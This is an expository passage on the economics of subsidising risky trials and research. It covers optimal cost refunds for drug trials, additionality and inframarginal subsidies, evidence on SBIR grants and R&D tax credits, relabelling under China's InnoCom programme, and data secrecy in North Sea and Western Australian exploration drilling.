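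Suppose also that approval is worth 500 to society and that its probability is 0.4 under the cautious plan and 0.5 under the persistent one. Society gets 200 with no refund but only 198 with a share just below 10 per cent, because the refund costs money without changing the plan. At 10 per cent, the developer switches to the persistent plan and society gets 250 − 4 = 246. At 20 per cent, society gets 242. The best share is therefore either zero or one at which the developer switches plans.

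To find these points, the computer works out the developer's best plans at the lowest and highest possible shares, then calculates where their profit lines cross. If a third plan does better at the crossing, the computer repeats the calculation on either side. If none does, the crossing is a switching point. The computer then compares society's gain at all the switching points. The main antibiotic simulation had 49 ranges of shares, each with a different best plan, and the search took about four and a half minutes.

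#### The antibiotic simulations

The simulated antibiotic cures 65 per cent of patients, against a benchmark of 50 per cent. The developer doesn't know this and initially considers every cure rate equally likely. It can run up to four trials of at most 200 patients each. A trial costs $48.9 million plus $66,000 per patient, and approval is worth $240 million to the developer. These figures come from published estimates. Artola Velasco and colleagues assumed that approval is worth $2 billion to society, and they also tested other values.

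The best refund was 10.8 per cent. Compared with the same sequence of trials without a refund, it raised the benefit to society by about 5.5 per cent and made the developer about 22 per cent less likely to give up. The benefit to society from the staged trials with this refund was more than 35 per cent higher than from a single trial of up to 800 patients with its own best refund, and 50 to 60 per cent higher than from a single trial with no refund. Most of the improvement therefore comes from testing in stages, which lets a developer run a small trial before committing to the cost of a large one.

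The best refund depends heavily on the assumptions, as the next table shows.

| Simulation | Best refund | Gain over a single trial with its best refund |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 10.8% | More than 35% |
| Fixed cost of $100 million a trial and $100,000 per patient | 55.1% | More than 20% |
| Developer slightly pessimistic at the start | About 40% | More than 40% |
| Developer optimistic at the start | None | About 18% or more |
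| Developer already well informed about the true cure rate | 23.4% | Small when approval is worth a lot to society |

In the high-cost case, the developer wouldn't start if the refund were smaller. When approval was worth $5 billion to the developer, the best refund was zero. All these simulations assume that the regulator knows the developer's initial beliefs, so they don't show how much the regulator would lose by misjudging them.

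#### What the model leaves out

In this model, a failed trial is worth nothing to society, although in practice drug companies learn from each other's failures. In the ten-firm example, a trial of a technology with a 0.6 chance of working was valuable only because a failure would stop other firms from adopting it. A refund paid on success would give the firm nothing after a failure, the only outcome that made the trial useful. Such a refund therefore suits trials that benefit others mainly through a successful product.

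Artola Velasco and colleagues also treat approval as equally valuable whether or not the drug works, so only the 5 per cent limit guards against approving ineffective drugs. They leave out trial duration, patient follow-up and other practical constraints, and assume that the regulator knows how much approval is worth to the developer.

The refund also makes past spending affect a developer's decision to continue. With a 55 per cent refund, a developer that has already spent $150 million gets $82.5 million back if the regulator approves the drug and nothing if it gives up. This can keep a promising programme going after an early setback, but it can also keep a developer testing a drug that no longer justifies another trial.

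### Paying short-sighted people to explore

The models so far involve firms that plan ahead. Other trials depend on a succession of people who each make one choice and care only about its immediate payoff. *Incentivizing Exploration* (Frazier, Kempe, Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2014) studies how to pay them. One of its examples is a funding agency that wants scientists to attempt risky research.

Each person sees all earlier results and picks the option with the highest expected payoff. Suppose a familiar method earns 10 each time, and a new one either earns 20 every time, with probability 0.4, or always earns nothing. The new method earns 8 on average, so nobody tries it. A payment of 2 is enough to persuade one person to try it. If it works, everyone who follows gains an extra 10. If each round counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, those later gains total 90 when the method works,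 or 0.4 × 90 = 36 on average.

In harder problems, the payer may have to pay for exploration many times and may prefer to accept some lost value instead. Frazier and colleagues measured both as shares of what a far-sighted planner could achieve by making every choice directly. If b is the share paid out, a is the share of value lost, and γ is the weight on the next round relative to the current one, the payer can guarantee any combination for which

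√a + √b > √γ.

No method can guarantee a combination for which the left side is smaller. With γ = 0.9, the limits are as follows.

| Payments, as a share of the planner's value | Value the payer can guarantee, as a share of the planner's value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 22.5% | 77.5% |
| 40% | 90% |
| 90% | 100% |

The first payments recover the most value, and recovering the last tenth costs more than recovering the first nine tenths. To reach these limits, the payer decides at random in each round whether to pay someone to make the planner's choice or leave them free to choose. These figures are for the worst possible problem, and in the example above a payment of 2 achieved far more.

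Under this approach, the researcher receives a payment for trying the chosen option, whatever the result, so failures earn as much support as successes. The approach requires every result to be public and the payer to know as much as the people it pays. It fits one-off grants to individual researchers better than subsidies to firms, because a firm that will use its own results already has a reason to explore.

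### Minimum cost shares in US energy research

Section 988 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005 sets minimum non-federal contributions for many projects that the US Department of Energy supports. Non-federal sources must normally provide at least 20 per cent of the cost of research and development, and at least 50 per cent of the cost of demonstration and commercial application projects. Basic research is exempt. The Energy Secretary can reduce or waive the 20 per cent requirement for applied research, and can reduce the 50 per cent requirement after considering the technological risk.

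The pattern broadly fits the formula B/(B + P) from the last section. A refund of 80 per cent is right when other people gain four times as much from a success as the firm does, and a refund of 50 per cent is right when they gain the same amount. Firms usually capture less of the benefit of early research than of a plant that is close to commercial use, so it makes sense to ask them to pay a smaller share of the cost of early research. However, the law doesn't require anyone to estimate each project's spillover, and two demonstration plants face the same minimum even if others would learn much more from one than from the other.

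A minimum contribution, such as half of the money, also gives a firm a reason to control costs, and the firm's willingness to pay it is evidence that it takes the project seriously. The requirement can also spread a limited public budget over more projects. But it may exclude a small firm that has a good project and little cash, and it favours firms that are confident enough to have gone ahead without public money. Lach and colleagues' results suggest that a large contribution is most useful when the payer can't observe the firm's effort. When the payer can, a small contribution and a high repayment on success would better direct money to the firms that need it.

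The department can't use that alternative for these awards, because section 988 bars it from requiring repayment of the federal share as a condition of an award. The department can count staff time and other in-kind contributions towards the firm's share, so it has to check their value. A firm that overstates that value can meet the 50 per cent requirement on paper while risking much less of its own money.

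## Avoiding payment for trials that would have run anyway

Suppose ten firms each plan a trial that costs 100, and the state refunds half the cost to each firm. Six would have run their trials without the refund. The state spends 500 and gets four extra trials, so each extra trial costs it 125. Fully funding only those four would have cost 400.

The other six are inframarginal trials, meaning subsidised trials that would have run without the subsidy. Additionality is the extent to which a subsidy causes trials that would not otherwise have run, and here it is 40 per cent. The cost to the treasury of each extra trial is

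matching rate × cost of a trial / additionality.

A refund therefore costs the treasury less than buying the extra trials outright only if additionality exceeds the matching rate. Additionality can also be partial, because a subsidy may merely speed up a project already under way, as Lach (2000) points out in *Do R&D Subsidies Stimulate or Displace Private R&D?*. The payer then buys an earlier result, which is worth less than a new trial.

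### What the unnecessary refunds cost

The refunds for the six inframarginal trials total 300. They use up no labour or materials, so they are a transfer from taxpayers to the firms' owners. But with a shadow cost of public funds of 0.3, society loses 90 in raising the money.

| | Six inframarginal trials | Four extra trials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Loss from raising the money | 90 | 60 | 150 |
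| Resources that the subsidy causes firms to use | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Cost to society | 90 | 460 | 550 |

Each extra trial therefore costs society 137.5, compared with 115 if the payer could exclude the other six. The scheme is worth running if the total gains to everyone from each extra trial exceed 137.5. The treasury's figure of 125 is the wrong one to compare with those gains, because it includes the transfers and leaves out the half of the cost that the firms pay.

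Rejecting a firm that needs the subsidy can lose society more than funding one that doesn't. Suppose each extra trial is worth 150. Funding an inframarginal trial loses society 15, but rejecting a trial that needed the subsidy loses 150 − 115 = 35. A screening rule therefore does harm if it rejects one trial that needed the subsidy for every two inframarginal trials it keeps out. Funding inframarginal trials is more harmful if the payer has a fixed budget and a queue of good applicants, because the 300 could then have supported six more extra trials.

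The research programme described earlier has the same problem, because the firm would have worked for about the first 4 of its 23.5 subsidised years without help. Those years make up about 17 per cent of the time but 24 per cent of the payer's expected spending, because a breakthrough may end the programme before the later years. The payer could avoid this spending by starting the refund only after the firm had paid for four years of research itself, but this works only if the payer knows that the firm's starting belief is 0.6. A firm that started at 0.3 would turn down the offer, although its research would be worthwhile for society and an ordinary 75 per cent refund would have persuaded it to begin.

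### Why the most promising trials need the least help

Payers often make the problem worse by choosing the best projects. Suppose again that a trial costs 10 and a success is worth 25 to the firm that runs it and 25 to another firm. Ten firms apply, with chances of success of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The six firms with chances above 0.4 would run their trials anyway. Only the trials with chances of 0.25 and 0.35 are worth running for the two firms together but would not run without help.

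If a payer funds the four most promising applicants, 80 per cent of its projects succeed on average, but all four trials would have run without its money. If it instead funds the two applicants that need help, it adds two trials, but only 30 per cent of its projects succeed on average. Comparing success rates would therefore favour the programme that added no trials.

Wallsten, in *The R&D Boondoggle*, argues that this happened in the United States. The Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR) requires federal agencies with large research budgets to set aside a share for small firms. Its guidelines told officials to choose proposals on technical merit and commercial potential, criteria a private investor might use. When Congress considered renewing the programme in 1991, one of its main supporters pointed out that one in four projects had led to a commercial product. A 1992 report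 by congressional auditors suggested that the Department of Defense might need to give more weight to commercial sales, because its projects reached the market less often than other agencies' did. An official who wanted a better result in the next report could fund safer projects. Lach makes a similar point about officials under pressure not to appear to waste public money.

### Ways to screen out trials that need no help

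A payer can ask applicants whether they would run the trial without the money, but every applicant has a reason to say no. Asking afterwards is no better, since a firm that hopes for another award will not report that it didn't need the last one. Many firms do hope for another. Of the 513 firms that Wallsten studied, 61 won more than ten awards each in three years. Investment plans that a firm wrote before the government announced the scheme are better evidence, because the firm had no reason to slant them.

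**Competitive bids.** A payer can ask firms to bid the smallest subsidy they would accept. Suppose that in the opening example the six confident firms would accept any amount, and the other four need at least 10, 20, 30 and 40. The payer takes the lowest bids and pays every winner the highest winning bid. If the firms bid honestly, the results are as follows.

| Extra trials | Trials the payer supports | Subsidy per trial | Total cost to the treasury | Cost per extra trial |
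|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 8 | 20 | 160 | 80 |
| 3 | 9 | 30 | 270 | 90 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 400 | 100 |

Bidding lowers the price, but the payer still funds trials that would have run anyway, because the firms that need no help can always bid lowest and win first. The fourth extra trial raises total spending by 130, because the payer has to raise the subsidy for all the other winners too. Paying each winner its own bid wouldn't solve this, because confident firms would then bid just below what they expected the others to bid. Firms can also bid low by planning a smaller, less informative trial, so the payer has to specify the trial before inviting bids.

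**Payment above a baseline.** If a firm ran six trials last year, the treasury can refund only the seventh trial onwards. If the firm runs ten this year and the refund is 50 per trial, the treasury pays 200 instead of 500. The US research tax credit rewards growth in spending over a base level, and the French credit has done so in part, according to *Optimal Taxation and R&D Policies* (Akcigit, Hanley and Stantcheva, 2016). The US base was once a moving average of the firm's past spending.

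Using a moving average as the baseline cancels most of the subsidy. Suppose the payer refunds half of any spending above the average of the previous three years. If a firm spends an extra 100 this year, it receives 50 now, but its baseline rises by 33.3 in each of the next three years, which cuts its refund by 16.7 each year. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, those losses are worth 45.4 today, so the refund of 50 is worth only 4.6. A fixed baseline avoids this, but over time it becomes a poor guide to what a firm would have spent without the subsidy, and a new firm has no past spending to measure.

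*Subsidizing Public Inputs* compares subsidies for increases in research with subsidies for its total amount in a laboratory experiment. In its model, research may lower a firm's production cost, and every other firm gets the same saving free, so firms do too little research. The experiment tested two subsidies of each kind, and one of each kind roughly copied features of schemes in the United States and Canada. The subsidies for increases generally did worse. Paying only for research above a baseline can therefore reduce government spending without making the subsidy better.

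A government can limit payment to the first trials of a kind. These usually teach other firms the most, and firms are most likely to wait for others to run them. Once a technology has worked, firms that want to use it have more reason to pay for their own trials. But it is hard to decide what counts as a new kind, because applicants will describe small variations as new. Firms may also rush into badly prepared trials to be among the first, and the first to apply may be the most confident firm, which would have gone ahead anyway.

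A payer could refuse to refund trials that the law requires, because much of the money would go to companies that would have run them anyway to get their drugs approved. But a company can also drop the drug. In the high-cost simulation by Artola Velasco and colleagues, the developer needs the trials for approval but wouldn't start them without a refund. Excluding required trials also gives an industry a reason to oppose new testing rules, since each new rule would end the subsidy for the trials it requires. If the law requires 300 patients and a company offers to test 400, the payer can still refund the cost of the extra 100.

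**Menus of terms.** A payer can offer several sets of terms and infer firms' prospects from their choices. The loans in the last section work this way, because confident firms expect to repay them and so decline them. The payer can also combine a refund with a levy on the profit from the technology. Suppose a trial costs 100, and the payer offers to refund 60 in return for a quarter of the profit before trial costs. A firm that expects a profit of 80 wouldn't run the trial alone, but under the offer it keeps 60 and pays 40, so it accepts. A firm that expects 300 would give up 75 to get 60, so it refuses and pays for its own trial.

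Firms that expect a profit between 100 and 240 would have run the trial anyway and still accept the offer. A levy of half the profit would narrow that range to between 100 and 120, but firms would then need to expect at least 80, instead of about 53, to run the trial. A high levy also gives them less reason to make the technology succeed.

Akcigit and colleagues worked out the best terms when firms differ in how well they turn research spending into innovations and the government can't see the difference. If extra spending is especially valuable to the most productive firms, a subsidy mainly enriches them, and the government should set it below the value of the spillover. If extra spending mainly makes firms' hidden efforts more productive, the subsidy should be larger. In estimates from US company accounts and patents, the best terms gave younger and less productive firms higher subsidies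 together with higher taxes on profits, which limits what a productive firm can gain by posing as a less productive one. A single subsidy rate with a single profit tax rate raised much less revenue. But few agencies could run such a scheme, because the government would have to measure each firm's age, its current and past research spending, and the quality of its innovations to set the subsidy.

### What firms do with their other projects

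Researchers usually judge whether a subsidy worked by how the firm's own research spending changed. That change can mislead, because firms run several projects at once and a subsidy for one affects the others. The table shows the possible cases, as set out by Lach, for a trial that costs 100, with half refunded, and another project that costs 60.

| Without the subsidy, the trial | Effect on the other project | Change in the firm's own spending | Change in total research |
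|---|---|---|---|
| Would not run | None | +50 | +100 |
| Would not run | The trial's equipment makes it worthwhile, so the firm starts it | +110 | +160 |
| Would not run | The firm is short of scientists and drops it | −10 | +40 |
| Would run | None | −50 | 0 |
| Would run | The firm uses the money it saved to start it | +10 | +60 |

The firm's own spending falls in the third case, even though the subsidy caused the trial, and rises in the last, even though the trial would have run anyway. The last case may still be a good outcome, but the payer chose the trial for what others would learn from it, and they may learn much less from the project the payer in effect paid for.

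Lach (2002) studied Israeli manufacturers in the 1990s, when the government typically paid half of a project's agreed budget and recovered the money through royalties if the project succeeded. If none of the subsidised projects would have run without the subsidy, and nothing else had changed, each shekel of subsidy would have added one shekel to the firm's own spending. Lach estimated that it added 0.23 shekels on average, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate in an earlier version of the paper was 0.41.

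The effect differed greatly between small and large firms. A shekel of subsidy led small firms to spend another 11 shekels of their own, while its estimated effect on large firms was negative but not statistically significant. The average was low because most of the money went to large firms. Eleven shekels is far more than matching alone could produce, so either the subsidies led small firms to start many other projects or the estimate is too high.

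### Two verdicts on American small-business grants

Wallsten (2000), in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, tested whether SBIR grants increased firms' own research. Firms that do more research also win more grants, so a simple comparison would not show the grants' effect. Wallsten used the size of each agency's SBIR budget to predict how many awards a firm would win. Agencies have to spend the whole budget, so a larger budget means more awards for reasons unrelated to any particular firm.

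The awards had no effect on employment. Each award was worth about $500,000 and was associated with a fall of about $530,000 in the firm's own research spending, which suggests that the grants added nothing to total research spending. But this result comes from 81 observations of companies listed on the stock market, because only they had to report their research spending. The reported t-statistic implies a 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall of about $80,000 to $980,000. Listed companies can also raise money more easily than most small firms, so they are the most likely to have done the research without a grant.

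Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, reached a more favourable conclusion about SBIR grants from the US Department of Energy. An earlier version, Howell (2014), *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, gives the details. The data cover 7,436 applicants, with rankings from 1995 onwards. Department officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing the number of awards, which a separate office set. The average competition had about ten applicants and fewer than two winners. Firms just above and just below the cutoff should therefore have been similar, apart from the grant.

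A first-stage grant of $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10 to 19 per cent, and its chance of earning revenue from 52 to 63 per cent. Winners also produced about three times as many patents within three years. Howell attributes these effects to the prototypes the money paid for, which let firms show investors that the technology worked.

Even here, most of the successes would have happened anyway. Of every 100 winners, 63 went on to earn revenue, but 52 of them would have done so without the grant. The programme therefore enabled 11 additional firms to earn revenue, at a cost of about $1.4 million each, and counting all 63 would overstate its effect. It also led to additional patents and venture capital investment.

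The second-stage grants, worth $1 million, had almost no measurable effect. Nearly 40 per cent of first-stage winners didn't apply for one, and a disproportionate number of those already had venture capital, according to NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's summary of the research. The rules seem to have put off these firms, because applicants could not change their business strategy or be more than half owned by investors. Screening rules can therefore drive away the strongest applicants as well as those that need no help.

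Differences between firms explain much of the disagreement between Wallsten and Howell. Howell found the largest effects among the youngest firms. Among larger firms that win many awards, the grants seem to replace private investment, both at the Department of Energy and in the Air Force. Howell recommended shifting money from large, later grants to a greater number of small, early ones, and from regular winners to first-time applicants. *The causal effects of R&D grants* used a method similar to Howell's on a European programme modelled on SBIR and also found sizeable effects on innovation and investment.

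Older research rarely had comparisons this good. David, Hall and Toole (1999) reviewed 35 years of statistical studies of whether public research money adds to private spending or replaces it, and called the findings ambivalent. A payer can make good comparisons possible by keeping, from the start, the scores of applicants who narrowly missed an award. Wallsten also favoured the economist Adam Jaffe's idea of funding a few rejected applications at random and turning down a few approved ones. Agencies have rarely been willing to do this, but it would measure additionality more directly than any other method in this section.

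### A British tax credit that pays for everything

British firms can claim research tax relief on all their qualifying research, not just on increases above a baseline, so much of the money goes to research that would have happened anyway. Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2020), in *Do tax incentives increase firm innovation?*, tested the relief using a rule change in 2008. The government raised the asset limit for the more generous rate, meant for small and medium-sized firms, from €43 million to €86 million. They compared firms whose assets in 2007 were just below €86 million with firms just above it.

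Firms below the limit more than doubled their research spending, and their patents rose by about 60 per cent. For the whole scheme between 2006 and 2011, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues estimated that each $1 of taxpayers' money led to about $2 of private research. In the opening example, each unit of refund led to only 0.8 units of extra trials.

A scheme can spend much of its budget on research that firms would have done anyway and still add more research than it costs, if its rate is low and firms respond strongly. Suppose a credit covers a quarter of the cost and a firm doubles its research from 100 to 200. The treasury pays 50, half of it for research the firm would have done anyway, and gets 100 of extra research, or 2 for every 1 it spends. With an 80 per cent refund and the same response, it would pay 160 for the same 100.

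The result depends on firms' strong response to the credit. *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2023) attributes that response to firms that had trouble raising money. Large firms that can easily borrow would probably respond less, so a credit on all their research would mostly pay for work they would have done anyway.

### Ordinary spending under a new name

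Firms can also claim a subsidy by reporting ordinary expenses as research. If two of the four extra trials in the opening example were relabeled routine work, the treasury would have paid 500 for two real trials, or 250 each.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, measured relabelling in China's InnoCom programme. From 2008, the programme cut a firm's profit tax rate from 25 to 15 per cent if its research spending reached a set share of sales. The share was 3 per cent for large firms, 4 per cent for medium-sized ones and 6 per cent for small ones.

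A large firm with sales of 1,000 million yuan, profits of 80 million and research spending of 25 million would reach the threshold and save 8 million in tax if it reported another 5 million of research. It could do the extra research or reclassify 5 million of office spending as research, which would cost it almost nothing. A similar firm that already spent 30 million on research would save the same 8 million without changing anything.

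As expected, many firms reported research spending just above the thresholds. Chinese accounting rules treat research as an administrative expense, so Chen and colleagues could check whether other administrative expenses changed at the same point. Those other expenses dropped sharply, which is hard to explain unless firms were relabelling them as research. Chen and colleagues fitted a model to these patterns and estimated that 24.2 per cent of the reported research spending was relabelled.

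In their simulations, larger tax cuts and lower thresholds attracted less productive firms with more reason to relabel. An ordinary credit did better than a threshold when firms had little reason to relabel, but a threshold could do better when relabelling was easy, because the tax authority could concentrate its audits on fewer firms.

Relabelling can also affect subsidies for investors. More than 14 countries and most US states give tax credits to angel investors, who put their own money into young firms. NBER reports that these credits raised the number of angel investments by about 18 per cent but did not appear to create high-tech firms or jobs. One reason is that company insiders and founders' relatives, who often invest anyway, could now describe their investments as angel investments.

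Evaluators can use patents to check for relabelling, since routine expenses don't produce inventions. The rise in patents is therefore evidence that much of the extra British research was real. Individual trials are easier to check than a research budget, because each has a design, a site, a date and a result that an auditor can ask to see.

### Trials that other firms stop running

A subsidy can also reduce the number of trials that other firms run. If one of the four extra trials in the opening example caused an unsubsidised firm to drop a trial, the treasury's cost per extra trial would rise from 125 to 167. This could happen through the labour market. Lach notes that some high-tech fields in Israel had a serious shortage of scientists and engineers, so a subsidised project could raise their pay or hire them away from other work.

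Free information can have the same effect. *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (Keller and Rady, 2020) adds a free source of information, such as published patents or journal articles, to the slot-machine model. Very patient firms see this background information as well as each other's results. They free-ride on both, so they run fewer trials when there is more background information.

How much they reduce depends on what Keller and Rady call the incentive to experiment:

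I = (expected gain from knowing the truth) / (expected loss from running the trial now).

With the payoffs from the Sydney experiment, 10 per second for the safe option and 25 or nothing for the risky one, I = 15p/(10 − 25p) at belief p. A firm runs trials if the others and the background source together supply less information than I, and waits if they supply more. When N identical firms each divide their time between trials and the safe option, each spends the share

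(I − k) / (N − 1)

on trials, where k is the amount of background information and one unit is what a firm produces by working on trials full-time. One more unit of k therefore reduces the firms' combined trials by N/(N − 1) units. Two firms cut back by two units, and three firms by one and a half, so the total amount of information falls.

A firm that a payer has hired to run trials full-time acts as a background source of information for the other firms. Suppose the payer hires one of three firms and there is almost no other information.

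| Belief that the risky option is good | Trials by all three firms, no subsidy | Trials by all three when the payer hires one full-time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.28 | 2.10 | 1.80 |
| 0.32 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

At a belief of 0.25, the hired firm works twice as hard, but the other two stop entirely and total effort falls by a third. The subsidy adds the most when the others are doing little. At 0.32 it changes nothing, because all three firms would have worked full-time anyway. Firms in this model don't discount the future, so the exact beliefs wouldn't carry over to firms that do. In the models with discounting, firms stop altogether once their belief is low enough, and hiring one of them then displaces no trials.

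The risk is greatest when several firms are already running some trials and waiting for each other. A payer can reduce it by offering every firm the same refund on trial costs instead of hiring one firm. The payer can also fund a trial that answers a question the other firms aren't working on.

The evidence on other firms is reassuring but indirect. Howell found no sign that winning firms harmed the losing firms in the same programme. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found that the British tax relief led to more innovation at firms with similar technology, especially in small fields. Neither study measured how many trials of the same technology other firms decided not to run.

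## Getting the results to others: drilling for oil and minerals

Published results can lead other firms to run fewer trials, but a payer who lets firms keep results secret loses the spillover it is paying for. In the ten-firm example, a trial cost 50 and was worth 8.2 to each firm, so the payer refunded 90 per cent of the cost because the other nine firms also benefited. If the firm hides the result, the trial is worth only 8.2 in total. The firm still accepts the refund, because it pays 5 and gains 8.2, but society loses 41.8. The other nine firms have the same incentive, and ten secret trials would cost 500 and produce gains of 82.

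A payer can prevent this with a disclosure condition, which requires the subsidy's recipient to publish or share the trial's results. But publication may reduce the firm's own gain. Suppose it lets competitors take 4 of the firm's 8.2. The firm would then pay 5 to gain 4.2, so it would turn the offer down. The trial is still worth 82 in total, but 77.8 of that now goes to others, so the right refund rises to about 95 per cent. Even without that loss, publication gives each firm a reason to wait for another to run the trial, because at the original 90 per cent refund the firm that runs it gains 3.2, while each of the others gains 8.2.

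The payer can reduce both effects by letting the firm keep its result private for a while, but then the others gain less. The next table uses a discount rate of 10 per cent a year and sets the refund equal to the others' share of the value. It leaves out any loss to competitors.

| When the other nine can act on the result | Value of the trial | Value after the cost of 50 | Refund rate |
|---|---|---|---|
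| At once | 82 | 32 | 90% |
| After six months | 78.6 | 28.6 | 90% |
| After two years | 69.2 | 19.2 | 88% |
| After five years | 54.0 | 4.0 | 85% |
| After seven and a half years | 44.3 | −5.7 | None |
| Never | 8.2 | −41.8 | None |

The rate hardly changes, but after about six years of secrecy the trial is no longer worth subsidising. The payer therefore has to set the release date before deciding whether to offer a refund.

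### Wells in the British North Sea

Charles Hodgson measured the effects of secrecy in *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry*, using records of exploration wells drilled between 1964 and 1990 in northern British waters. The government divided the sea into blocks of about 22 by 18 kilometres and chose which companies could drill in each one. It required little drilling, typically three wells for every seven blocks in the most sought-after areas during the 1970s. Companies explored only 49 per cent of the blocks they held, and in almost a quarter of the explored blocks they drilled the first well after the deadline for the required work.

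About one well in five found oil. Companies drilled ten exploration wells on average before building a production platform on a block, so one result was rarely enough to decide whether to build one. Companies could also learn about nearby blocks from each result, because the chances of success on neighbouring blocks had a correlation of 0.47. A well three or more blocks away was almost no use as a guide.

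A company owned the data from its wells for about five years, and then the government published them. The government often released data late and in batches, so the actual delay averaged about six years. Some results got out earlier. Companies could trade data, they shared staff and contractors, and a successful well may have looked different from a dry one to anyone watching.

#### How often rivals saw a result

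Nobody recorded which companies knew what, so Hodgson inferred it from where they drilled. Companies were more likely to drill near earlier successes and less likely to drill near failures, and they responded to rivals' wells between 20 and 50 per cent as strongly as to their own. In the model, a company sees each rival's result either immediately, with probability α, or when the government publishes it. In the simplest case,

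α = (response to a rival's success − response to a rival's failure) / (response to own success − response to own failure).

Suppose a company is 10 percentage points more likely to drill again after its own well succeeds than after it fails, and 6.4 points more likely after a rival's well succeeds than after it fails. Then α is 6.4/10, or 0.64. This is also the estimate for the North Sea, where companies behaved as if they saw 64 per cent of rivals' results before publication. The method assumes that a company responds to a rival's result it has seen exactly as it would to its own.

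Each month, a company in the model chooses whether to drill on one of its blocks and whether to develop one. It considers the cost, the oil it expects, what it would learn, and what it could learn by waiting. Hodgson estimated average costs of $36 million for an exploration well and $870 million for developing a block, then changed one feature of the model at a time. Surplus here means oil revenue, including the government's share, minus costs.

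| Simulation | Exploration wells | Blocks developed | Surplus, $ billion | Surplus discounted to 1964, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rules | 1,554 | 34 | 42.4 | 5.4 |
| No company waits for rivals' results | 1,675 | 56 | 64.5 | 9.3 |
| Companies see every result but don't change how they decide | 1,574 | 39 | 52.3 | 7.0 |
| Companies see every result and adjust | 1,557 | 37 | 39.8 | 4.7 |
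| Companies see every result and maximise joint profit | 2,202 | 89 | 81.6 | 13.0 |

To remove free-riding, Hodgson simulated companies that believed that their rivals would never drill again and that hidden results would never come out. They explored about 1.5 years sooner, and surplus rose by 52 per cent. They drilled only 8 per cent more wells but developed two thirds more blocks, partly because they learned faster where the oil was. Perfect sharing of results, with companies deciding as before, raised surplus by 24 per cent. Companies wasted fewer wells on areas that a rival already knew to be poor, and exploration wells per developed block fell from 47 to 42.

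A regulator can't simply collect either gain, because companies know their rivals will drill and would wait more if they could see every result. In the table, the extra waiting eliminates the whole benefit of sharing.

#### Why five years was a poor choice

Hodgson also simulated confidentiality windows of 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 years, letting companies adjust to each. Publishing the data at once gave the highest surplus, 28 per cent above the five-year rule on the discounted measure. A window of 7.5 years also gave a higher surplus than five.

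A shorter confidentiality window makes companies wait more but waste fewer wells. Cutting it from five years to zero reduced the number of exploration wells by about 2.5 per cent and raised the number of blocks developed per well by 11.6 per cent. A longer window discourages waiting because later results are worth less. At the model's discount rate, a result due in five years is worth 62 per cent of one available today, and a result due in 7.5 years is worth 49 per cent. Some companies therefore wait for results under a five-year window but not under a 7.5-year one. Up to 7.5 years, the benefit of less waiting outweighs the extra wells wasted because results stay hidden. Beyond that, the waste is greater than the benefit. Further secrecy deters little more waiting, partly because 64 per cent of results leak whatever the rule.

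The case for a zero window is weaker than the 28 per cent figure suggests. Publishing every result immediately should be the same policy as the simulation in which companies see every result and adjust, but that simulation came out below the actual rules, at 4.7 against 5.4. Hodgson does not explain the discrepancy. The simulations also predict fewer developed blocks than companies actually developed. The evidence for the two opposing effects is stronger than the evidence for the exact ranking of the windows.

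A government can also reduce waiting by licensing neighbouring blocks to the same company, which then keeps more of the benefit of its own wells. Hodgson simulates this and reports a gain of 4 per cent. But every figure for that simulation is identical to the figure for an unrelated simulation about oil prices, so one set is probably a copying error.

The confidentiality window was a single rule for two problems, and changing it to reduce one would make the other worse. A payer who also offers a subsidy can publish early to prevent wasted wells and use the refund to offset the stronger temptation to wait. Hodgson did not simulate subsidies, but the joint-profit simulation gives a rough ceiling for what early publication and a subsidy could achieve together, which is more than double the discounted surplus under the actual rules.

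### Western Australia's drilling refunds

Western Australia combines the two. Its Exploration Incentive Scheme began in April 2009, and the state's geological survey manages it, according to the Government of Western Australia's *Exploration Incentive Scheme (EIS)*. Since July 2019, rents on mining tenements (licences and leases to explore or mine an area) have funded it. The scheme pays for government surveys and company projects, and its best-known part refunds up to half of a company's direct drilling costs.

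*Guidelines for Submission of Applications* (2026), from Western Australia's Department of Mines, Petroleum and Exploration, sets out the terms for the latest round, the 34th. The refund is capped at A$220,000 for a project of one or two holes at least 600 metres deep, A$180,000 for other projects, and A$40,000 for individual prospectors, who have their own pool of money. A company therefore has to spend at least A$360,000 to get the full A$180,000. The drilling contractor must be a separate business, so that the invoices come from a third party. The department also refunds half the cost of moving the rig to the site, up to a limit that is higher in remote areas.

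A panel of officials scores the applications, and industry representatives moderate the scores. Gaps in geological knowledge and under-explored areas count for 76 per cent of the score. This part favours projects that test a new idea about where minerals lie or drill where earlier drilling was ineffective. The other 24 per cent is for technical merit, such as the planned analyses and whether the drilling produces a solid core of rock. Second and later applications from the same or related companies lose points. These criteria come closer to measuring a spillover than does commercial promise, which American small-business grants rewarded.

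None of the criteria concerns whether the company would drill without the refund. One rule helps a little, because a company can't count the refund towards the minimum spending that its tenement requires. But companies' need for the refund varies with the market. In the 32nd round, 64 per cent of the successful applications were for gold exploration, and the Government of Western Australia's *Exploration Incentive Scheme to boost search for mineral deposits* attributes this largely to record prices. High prices also make companies more willing to pay for their own gold drilling.

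#### How the results come out

The company pays for all the drilling first. Within two weeks of finishing, it sends the department an interim report with its drilling logs and invoices, and the department pays 80 per cent of the refund. The company gets the other 20 per cent for delivering a final report and the core within three months of the end of drilling. Six months after the first payment, the department puts everything on open file, where anyone can use it.

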